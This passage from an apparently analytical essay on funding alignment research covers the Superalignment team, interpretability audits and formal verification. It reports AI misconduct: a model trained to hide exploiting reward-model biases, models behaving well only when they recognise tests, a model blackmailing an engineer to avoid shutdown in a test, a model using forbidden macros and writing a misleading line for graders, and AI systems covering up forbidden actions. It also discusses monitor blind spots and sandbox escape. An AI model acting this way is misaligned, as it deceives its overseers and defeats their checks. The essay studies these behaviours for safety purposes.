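OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. About 25 people remained. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

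One source told Kahn that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first ten months without breaking its promise. A funder who wants a pledge to survive a change of management needs to specify amounts and dates.

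In the short time it existed, the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. Its members also moved to other parts of the company. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considers the case for placing safety researchers within OpenAI's main research group, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

OpenAI ended the Superalignment team after less than a quarter of the planned time, apparently with far less than the planned compute. This is evidence that a company may not keep paying for a large alignment bet, even one it has publicly called critical, but not that the team's research plan was wrong. Superalignment's managers had to compete with OpenAI's products for chips, whereas NIF's managers could justify its funding to Congress by pointing to nuclear weapons.

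### What the seven cases can show

Four of these seven programmes succeeded, but that is almost no evidence about the odds for a new one, because people remember successes much better than failures. If one large bet in five succeeds, and people later hear about 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, then 53% of the bets they hear about will be successes.

Several groups spent decades building and running cooled metal cylinders to detect gravitational waves. They had steady support from NSF but never made a confirmed detection. Few people outside physics have heard of them, so a list of famous bets on gravitational waves would include only LIGO, which succeeded.

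The list has a second bias, because anyone looking for programmes that staked much on one result will find programmes with thresholds. The seven cases show that some research pays off only past a threshold, but not how common this is or whether it is true of any alignment agenda.

The comparison between the cases is more informative, although the entries below are judgements and not measurements.

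| Programme | Known threshold beforehand? | Measure of the distance left | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Roughly | Amount and purity of material | An explosion |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes, set by regulators | Early trials | Trial against a placebo |
| LIGO | Yes | Detector noise | Matching signals at two distant sites |
| NIF | Yes, but simulations misjudged how to reach it | Fusion energy released | More energy out than in |
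| Cyc | No | None that was reliable | Learning by itself, loosely defined |
| MIRI, 2017 to 2020 | No | None published | None published |
| Superalignment | No | Tests on deliberately misaligned models | Convincing the experts |

The top four succeeded and the bottom three did not. The two groups differ in subject and budget as well as in whether they had a measurable threshold, so their results don't show that such a threshold leads to success. NIF's running costs in 2012 were about 60 times MIRI's total spending in 2020. If alignment has a threshold as expensive as LIGO's, a few people working for three years would have failed however good their ideas were. The record also fits there being no such threshold, in which case MIRI's failure is evidence about only one approach.

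A calculated threshold can also be wrong. NIF's managers relied on simulations and expected ignition a decade too early, and LIGO's first signal came from a different kind of source than the one used to set its target. Measurement was more dependable, because the NIF team could see how much energy each experiment released. Alignment researchers have no physical theory for calculating how good a lie detector has to be. They can still measure how many planted lies it catches, although planted lies may be easier to catch than real ones.

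Weber's claimed detections of gravitational waves show how an unclear test can cause trouble even in physics. Weber sincerely believed his cylinders had worked, respected theorists were partly persuaded, and several other groups had to build detectors to settle the matter. The delay did no harm beyond some lost years, but a company that wrongly believes it has solved alignment might release a dangerous model before anyone else can repeat the work.

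The other large difference is time. LIGO took 24 years from its first construction money to its first detection, and NIF took 13 years from completion to ignition. Funders who expect AI to match the best human researchers within a year or two can't wait that long. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed moved fast enough, but both began with a good idea of what success required and then spent billions of dollars to achieve it.

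## Evidence on interpretability from tests and deployed models

The Superalignment team planned to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. Interpretability researchers have since run such tests and have also used their tools on models that Anthropic later released. The results are good evidence that a partial reading of a model can already help people find and fix problems, but much weaker evidence about whether interpretability could rule out a hidden dangerous goal.

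### Ruling out a hidden goal

The argument for a step starts from a model so good at deceiving people that its developers can't prove it safe by watching what it does. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* describes the usual conclusion that developers have to look inside the model, because faking internal processes seems much harder than faking words. Olah's warning about incomplete maps then applies, since a dangerous goal could be in a part of the network that nobody has mapped.

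This doesn't by itself make a partial search worthless. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, which is equally likely to be in any part of the network, and researchers map some of the network and find nothing.

| Share of the network mapped | Remaining chance of a dangerous goal |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 0.1% |
| All of it | 0% |

The risk falls roughly in line with the share mapped. If a developer refused to release anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous goal, the payoff would jump at about 98% mapped, but only because of that rule.

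The usefulness of interpretability would rise sharply past a threshold if dangerous goals were most likely to be in the parts of a network nobody can read. Training could cause this, because if developers correct every bad goal they can see, the bad goals that survive will be the ones they can't see. A map of 90% of the network could then be nearly useless.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* rejects its author's earlier view that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. It agrees that judging a model by its behaviour has deep flaws, but argues that people who hold the earlier view assume, without much reason, that interpretability has no flaws as deep.

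### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but try to name the features afterward. A probe is much simpler. Researchers train a small classifier on the activations to distinguish examples with some property from examples without it, such as honest answers from dishonest ones.

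Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team mostly judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or how reducing it would affect what the tool could do. Cyc's staff had the same problem with their count of statements.

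The team learned more by comparing the autoencoders with ordinary probes. A probe can rely on a coincidental pattern in its training examples and then fail on unfamiliar text. The team predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would fail less often, because people could interpret what it was relying on. The prediction was mostly wrong. Results were similarly poor when the team tried to make models forget chosen knowledge.

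Autoencoders did reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model internally distinguishes the people and places it can recall facts about from those it can't. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off collecting examples of it than using autoencoders, and it cut back its autoencoder work in 2025. This is a setback for one route to full understanding but hardly for interpretability in general, since probes also read a model's internals.

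### Finding a planted goal

A harder test is to hide a goal in a model and ask people who don't know the goal to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The invented study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour by mistake, such as recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to work out that the model is exploiting known errors in its scoring, which explains dozens of otherwise unrelated quirks.

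The three human teams that had access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The training data mattered a great deal. In later experiments, AI agents passed the audit when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented study. The successful agents may in effect have been using the autoencoder to search the training data. Such a search would be much less useful against a goal that came from a handful of documents, or from no particular document.

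In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), on the same model. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. The finished NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

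According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents with an NLA found the planted goal in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

I think the 12% to 15% somewhat overstates how useful the NLA would be in practice. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers trained this NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located the model's knowledge of reward-model biases. When they trained NLAs on a later layer, the explanations often mentioned individual quirks but not their common cause. An auditor who didn't know a model's goal wouldn't know which layer to read. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks, and agents that could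 search only the pretraining documents did well without it.

### When a model recognises the test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and measured a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The tests were measuring its ability to recognise them instead of how it would behave when it believed the situation was real.

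Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took two prompts, only one of which suggested a test, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction as Sonnet 4.5 worked through the scenarios, the misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8%.

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* treats this as a case where very incomplete understanding was enough. Nobody knew in detail how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, and even after years of investment, sparse autoencoders didn't beat a direction calculated from one pair of prompts. The 8% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave, because steering only partly removed its awareness of the tests. Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect, and the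 DeepMind team regards ruling that out as a core difficulty of this work. But the result did show that the original 0% couldn't be trusted, which a developer needs to know before releasing a model.

Researchers have since used NLAs to look for suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens (short pieces of text) from each response by Claude Opus 4.6, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular measure of coding ability. It was below 1% on conversations with ordinary users.

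Nobody can check these figures directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. The researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. It fell when they steered the model away from awareness of tests and rose when they steered towards it, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This supports using NLAs to compare tests, as the paper recommends.

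The method did badly on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The NLA flagged fewer responses than plain reading did, because the model had written its suspicion in a small part of a long response and the 50 sampled tokens usually missed it. If a telltale thought appears in 5% of tokens, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including it. The chance falls to 39% if the thought appears in 1% of tokens, and to 5% if it appears in 0.1%.

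### Explaining odd behaviour

Interpretability research has succeeded most dependably on behaviour that someone had already noticed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found examples.

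In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result, and a separate method that traces which features influenced an answer supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

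The NLA explanations suggested something worse about Claude Mythos Preview. On one training task, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about why, but the explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, had earlier traced a simpler fault to a single feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm and for refusing combined to draw the model's attention away from the right answer. Turning down one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 58 of the 67 lost answers.

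In each of these cases the researchers could check the explanation by searching training data, using another tool, or changing the model and observing the effect. They needed to check because NLA explanations sometimes contain invented details. One explanation of a rhyming couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a passage were right more often than specific ones, as were claims that recurred across several tokens compared with those that appeared only once. They could measure this only for claims about the text, and false claims about the model's internal state are much harder to catch.

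### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described how it would work after giving up on completely reverse-engineering models. Its researchers might test, for instance, whether they can find a planted goal or predict which prompt change will stop a model from deceiving people. The team now tries the simplest method first and limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that would test the result.

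It gave several technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model to see what it did, other parts compensate and spoil the experiment. Newer models also work through long tasks with many tool calls, so a full explanation would have to cover much more. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

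Time was also a factor in the DeepMind team's change of direction. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five because it thinks those are the most important cases to influence. A team with those priorities would drop a research programme that needs fifteen years, even if it were certain to succeed. The change is therefore good evidence that the team thinks full understanding is far off, but little evidence about how valuable full understanding would be.

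Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had historically focused mainly on fully explaining how networks work, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some measurements now support the worry that models will put less of their thinking into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

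Demand for investigations has also grown. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers then have to explain publicly what happened, and Lindsey notes that the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking". The team also wants to predict how training will shape the alignment of future models.

Some of the newer work is still fairly basic. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The original averaged measurements from many positions in the text, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations, mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings, and more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Improvements like this are gradual, and other researchers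 can use them without waiting for a complete theory.

Amodei set a more demanding target in 2025. He hoped that people would understand AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful, and he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. It isn't close to that yet. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, reports that Anthropic considers methods that read a model's internals too unreliable to be the main line of defence, though they can catch things that other monitoring misses. An auditor that finds a planted goal one time in seven or eight is a big improvement on the previous tools, but its success rate would have to rise several-fold in the coming year for it to be reliable.

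### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made the opposite case in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, also in December 2025. He compared fully understanding a model to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a whole program run. Programmers can also look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each value rules out only a few explanations and may be misleading. A debugger often shows at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help in this way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as whether or not a model is scheming.

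He also argues that very capable AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A steering direction from one pair of prompts gives no indication of when it will fail. This is the strongest reason I can see to keep funding ambitious work, because people who believe in a threshold expect tools to fail without warning on the most capable model.

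Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and its explanations pass a slightly stricter test of completeness. However, the team does this in small models that it trains from scratch to be easy to understand. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models, and hopes first to fully understand a model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

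*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who study internals have extra costs but must compete on the same measures as researchers who simply prompt the model, so work survives because it scored well, not because it led to understanding. It considers NLAs a failure on both counts, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may be invented. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* doubts that people can plan for the most important breakthroughs at all, since Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he invented it.

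The complaint about NLAs seems too harsh to me, because NLAs pointed researchers to faulty training data, which the researchers then found. The comment about Newton is harder to answer, but it would justify almost any research, so it can't help a funder choose between ambitious interpretability and another long shot.

A commenter replying to Gao makes a more specific argument. If developers use an interpretability tool to spot bad thoughts and then train the model until the tool stops finding any, the training may remove some of those thoughts but change others into a form the tool can't read. Clean results therefore become weaker evidence the more a developer relies on the tool. The commenter expects this to limit how much pragmatic methods can achieve. Full understanding might have a higher limit, because developers could find and fix the cause of a problem, and there would be fewer places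 in the model where bad thoughts could go undetected.

The most sceptical commenter argues that full understanding is impossible because an AI system takes in much of the detail of the world, and no human mind can hold it all. The commenter also asks why Gao's goal should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic if Gao would settle for answers that are merely far more robust than today's. Still, the commenter wants most of the ambitious agendas to continue, partly because they are more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. The DeepMind team likewise calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out success with more time and money. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp is right about something important, and that the pragmatic camp recognises that research has to start from real behaviour and data.

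The disagreement is mostly about how many people should do each kind of work, and the answer depends heavily on AI labour. Another supporter of ambitious work thinks the existing agendas could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Sina reports that Anthropic has made early progress in using AI agents to locate components of a model that matter for alignment. If AI can do most of those ten years of work in one year, the deadline that pushed both teams towards short-term work is a much weaker objection.

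### Debugging, monitoring and assurance

Returns on debugging look steady. Someone who traced the Russian answers to faulty training data got the full benefit of that discovery, whatever else remained unexplained. With a better tool, researchers find more causes or find them faster. They can usually test an explanation, so a wrong one wastes only a few days. Returns may well diminish as researchers deal with the easier faults. I see only a low threshold, which is that a tool must be good enough to point researchers to the right place to look, and several tools have already passed it.

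Monitoring is different because bad behaviour is rare and people can check only a limited number of alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain something dangerous, and a monitor flags half of those 100. Suppose also that staff can read 1,000 flagged transcripts, chosen at random if more are flagged.

| Harmless transcripts that set off an alarm | Total alarms | Dangerous transcripts that staff find |
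|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,040 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10,049 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,050 | 48 |
| 0.01% | 150 | 50 |

The first two tenfold improvements in the false alarm rate each multiply the number of discoveries by about ten, and the last adds almost nothing. The return is therefore S-shaped, and it is steepest around the point where staff can keep up with the alarms. Compute requirements have a similar effect. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens to explain each activation. At 300 tokens per explanation, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring. Probes need far less compute, and a developer can use their results to choose which transcripts to examine with an NLA. Combining tools that aren't good enough alone may therefore be enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

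The auditing game gives a rough idea of how far interpretability is from providing assurance, meaning confidence that a model has no dangerous goal. Suppose an agent with an NLA audits the model that has a 5% chance of a dangerous goal. If the goal is there, the agent finds it 12% to 15% of the time, and it never reports one that isn't there. After one clean audit, the chance of a dangerous goal is still about 4.4%. After ten, it is between 1.0% and 1.4%, but only if the audits fail independently. If they all fail because the NLA reads the wrong layer, ten clean audits provide no more assurance than one.

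More audits with the same tool therefore can't provide much assurance, and the payoff probably does come late. Researchers would need a low miss rate on goals that a capable model has a reason to hide, and nobody has measured one. A funder who wants to know how far off such a rate is could pay one group to plant many kinds of goal in models, some trained specifically to escape the tools, and another group to search for them without knowing which models have planted goals.

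## Evidence on formal verification from costs and completed proofs

Ten audits of a model may all miss the same hidden goal. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, so formal verification could in principle give the assurance that audits can't. For decades, formal verification cost too much for almost all software. In 2026, AI systems began writing huge numbers of proofs, and the main difficulty now is deciding what to prove.

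### What a proof establishes

For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might store the first number, read through the rest, and replace the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. The specification defines what counts as a correct answer, and a separate program, the checker, examines every step of the proof that the code meets the specification.

To prove this program correct, someone first shows that after it reads one number, the remembered number is one of the numbers read so far and at least as large as all of them. They then show that reading one more number never makes this false, so it must still be true at the end, however long the list is. The argument doesn't work for an empty list, so the proof has to assume there is at least one number. If the proof left out the case where the next number equals the remembered one, the checker would reject the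 whole proof.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak specification for the same task, one that requires only that the answer isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and the proof that it does is valid.

| Specification | Whole numbers it allows for the list 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|
| The answer isn't negative | 0, 1, 2 and so on |
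| The answer is in the list | 3, 5 or 7 |
| The answer is at least as large as everything in the list | 7, 8, 9 and so on |
| Both of the last two | 7 |

A proof counts only if it establishes its whole specification, but specifications vary in how much they demand and in how much they cover, from one function to a whole operating system. A proof for the second row would have some value even to a developer who never completed one for the fourth.

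### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the verification, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel has only 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), which works out to about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

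At the seL4 team's pace, one person can verify about 435 lines of code a year. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used software of up to 200,000 lines as one of the lower-risk options for funders. A program of that size would take about 460 person-years at the same pace. Verification therefore made sense only for small programs that a great deal depended on.

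### What AI changed

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, then a new coding agent from Anthropic, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Theorem, a formal verification company, tested whether AI models could translate 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and prove the translations correct. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that the models handled 97% of the statements alone. People solved the six hardest in about two working days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the same job would have taken people about 2.75 person-years.

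Much larger proofs followed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

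| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2005 | A compiler for the C language | 42,000 | People, in about 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | An operating-system kernel | 200,000 | People, in about 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | One theorem | 13 million | Claude, in 11 days |
| 123 libraries, 2026 | Absence of crashes | 180 million | Claude |

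The line counts exaggerate the change. An AI has little reason to keep its proofs short, and proving that a program won't crash is a much weaker result than proving that a kernel meets its specification. Even so, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person per year.

Formal verification is the clearest example among alignment agendas of how a capability threshold can make work feasible. Doubling the budget for hand-written proofs in 2015 might have produced a second seL4, but not 123 verified libraries. Better models weren't quite enough by themselves, though. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the software Claude used for Fermat, reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of their progress and repeated each other's work. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of which results depended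 on which.

The history also helps to show whether unfinished human work is useful to the AIs that take it over. Money spent on tools kept its value, because Claude relied on proof languages and checkers that people had spent decades developing, and nobody would trust 13 million lines without a checker. Mathematicians had also been working since 2024 on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they expected to take years. Funding that particular proof could have saved Claude 11 days at most, though such projects also add to shared libraries of results.

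### Specifications that ask for too little

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so a mathematician can read the statement and leave the 13 million lines of proof to the checker. Most software has no such short statement of what must be proved, and when an AI writes both the program and its specification, the specification can omit nearly everything that matters.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often a verifier accepts a program without checking that its answer is correct. They reproduced an existing method in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no condition for the answer to meet, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. For most programs, the verifier had established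 only more basic facts, such as that the program would eventually stop.

Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" percentage. They don't blame the method, since the example in its prompt had no such condition either. Their own system requires every program to refer to a specification, yet on two other sets of problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed tests the system hadn't been given. The specifications may not be to blame for every failure.

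A program labelled "verified" can also fail because of code its proof doesn't cover. AI agents produced lean-zip, a compression program with a complete proof of correctness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing it with many unusual inputs and finding a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, in the Lean software that runs the program. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, report two bugs after 105 million runs, both outside the code that the proof covered.

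Verifying the finished machine code can shrink this unproved part, because nobody then has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports what may be the first published proof to cover the machine code of an entire Linux program on x86, the most common type of desktop and server processor.

Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided writing specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they automatically converted existing tests, which feed random data to a library and check for crashes, into the claim that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. This claim doesn't depend on the library's purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only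 at 239 chosen entry points and within a model of one type of processor and of Linux.

Other specifications are also available ready-made. Claude checked the Linux kernel's version of one compression method against the public standard that defines it. Theorem's textbook translations only had to match the originals. When nothing like this exists, people still have to decide what the program should do. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through 1,595 sessions on parts of a single decompression library, and people kept control of the specifications throughout. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the other evidence is consistent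 with their conclusion.

### The software around a model

Formal verification has made the most progress on the ordinary software that runs AI systems and limits what they can access. This software has precise rules, and AI can now write many of the proofs.

How the returns on formal verification grow depends on which failures a developer is worried about. If the worry is ordinary bugs, each proof removes some, and returns are steady or diminishing. Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed and prepared fixes for them, which are useful even if nobody verifies another library.

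When an attacker needs only one flaw, as a capable AI trying to leave its sandbox would, each additional proof adds more security than the last. Suppose a sandbox has ten components, each with an independent 20% chance of containing a usable flaw, and proving a component correct removes that chance. With no proofs, the sandbox has an 11% chance of having no usable flaws. The first proof raises that chance to 13%, and the tenth raises it from 80% to 100%.

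Good design can make the payoff depend less on verifying every component. If nine components can reach the outside world only through a small kernel like seL4, a proof about the kernel provides much of the assurance that proofs about all ten would. In practice, even proofs about all ten fall short of complete assurance, because the hardware may not behave as they assume.

Proofs can also show which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. This cryptographic proof covers only that response, not every possible input, and the response could still be harmful. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that auditors could use such proofs to check that the model the public uses is the one that outsiders evaluated.

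*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (智东西, 2026) reports that in a test on a 400-billion-parameter model, the proof for one request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. An earlier system needed 93.6 gigabytes and nearly 18 hours to check its proof for the same model, although the hardware and tasks were different. Making the proof still takes a lot of resources. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what an ordinary response requires.

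A company could instead prove a random sample of its responses. Proving one in every thousand would add about 7% to 10% to its computing costs. If the company secretly used a different model for 1,000 responses, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time, rising to 99% for 5,000 responses. This works only if the company has to commit to each response before it learns which ones it must prove. Under that condition, partial use of this technique would deter large-scale cheating, but not the substitution of a single response.

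### Small networks

A neural network is a program, and researchers can prove exact properties of a small one. For example, a network might have one input, x, between 0 and 2, and two neurons that each pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The first neuron receives x, the second receives x − 1, and the network outputs the first neuron's result minus the second's. The task is to prove that this output never exceeds 1.

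Bounding each neuron separately shows only that the output is at most 2, because the first neuron gives at most 2 and the second gives at least 0. Splitting the proof into two cases shows that the output is at most 1. When x is at most 1, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is x. When x is above 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is 1.

Each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can dismiss most cases early, but in *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the hardest examples may still take far too long. They still proved useful properties of networks with 300 neurons each, built for a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

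Each property proved about a small aircraft network is useful to whoever deploys it, but the same research has little value to a funder worried about frontier models until it works on vastly larger networks. Faster solvers would not be enough, because researchers also have to specify the property they want to prove. The aircraft networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so engineers can state in numbers when the system should report that the way is clear, but nobody can define deception in terms of a language model's inputs and outputs.

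Developers could instead check each of the network's answers. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI return every answer with a machine-checkable proof. This suits questions that mathematics can settle, such as whether a program meets its specification, much better than it suits advice on whom to hire.

### A frontier model in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the most ambitious version of the agenda. In its proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

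Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. The water is 8 metres deep, and the specification requires it to stay below 10. In the world model, a storm lasts at most five hours and raises the water by at most 0.3 metres an hour. The AI plans to keep the gates closed to save water. The verifier proves that the depth can reach at most 9.5 metres, so it approves the plan.

Then a storm raises the water by 0.5 metres an hour for five hours, and the reservoir overflows even though the proof contained no mistake. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof about a model of the world is only as reliable as that model.

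The engineers could have made the model more cautious. It only needs to allow for every storm that might come, not predict the weather. If it had allowed for 0.5 metres an hour, the verifier would have rejected the plan, and the AI would have had to release just over half a metre of water beforehand. But if a model of the whole world allowed for every possibility, the verifier would probably reject almost any action.

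They could also have checked the model against events in real time. After the first hour the water would have stood at 8.5 metres, above the model's maximum of 8.3, and a simple backup system could then have opened the gates. This check helps when a wrong assumption can be detected before the damage is done, but not when the first sign of the error is the start of the catastrophe.

Even a wrong model has one advantage over testing, because its assumptions are written down. An engineer who knows the valley can object to the figure of 0.3. People who test an AI also assume that their tests resemble the situations it will face, but they often don't write that down.

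These answers are convincing for reservoirs, where a few measurable quantities decide the outcome. The effects of a general-purpose AI depend on what millions of people do after reading its responses, and no one has a mathematical model of that or a specification of which results would be acceptable. For general-purpose AI, the payoff from verification probably does come in a late step, and cheaper proofs bring that step closer only if the world model and the specification are developed too.

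### How ARIA redirected its money

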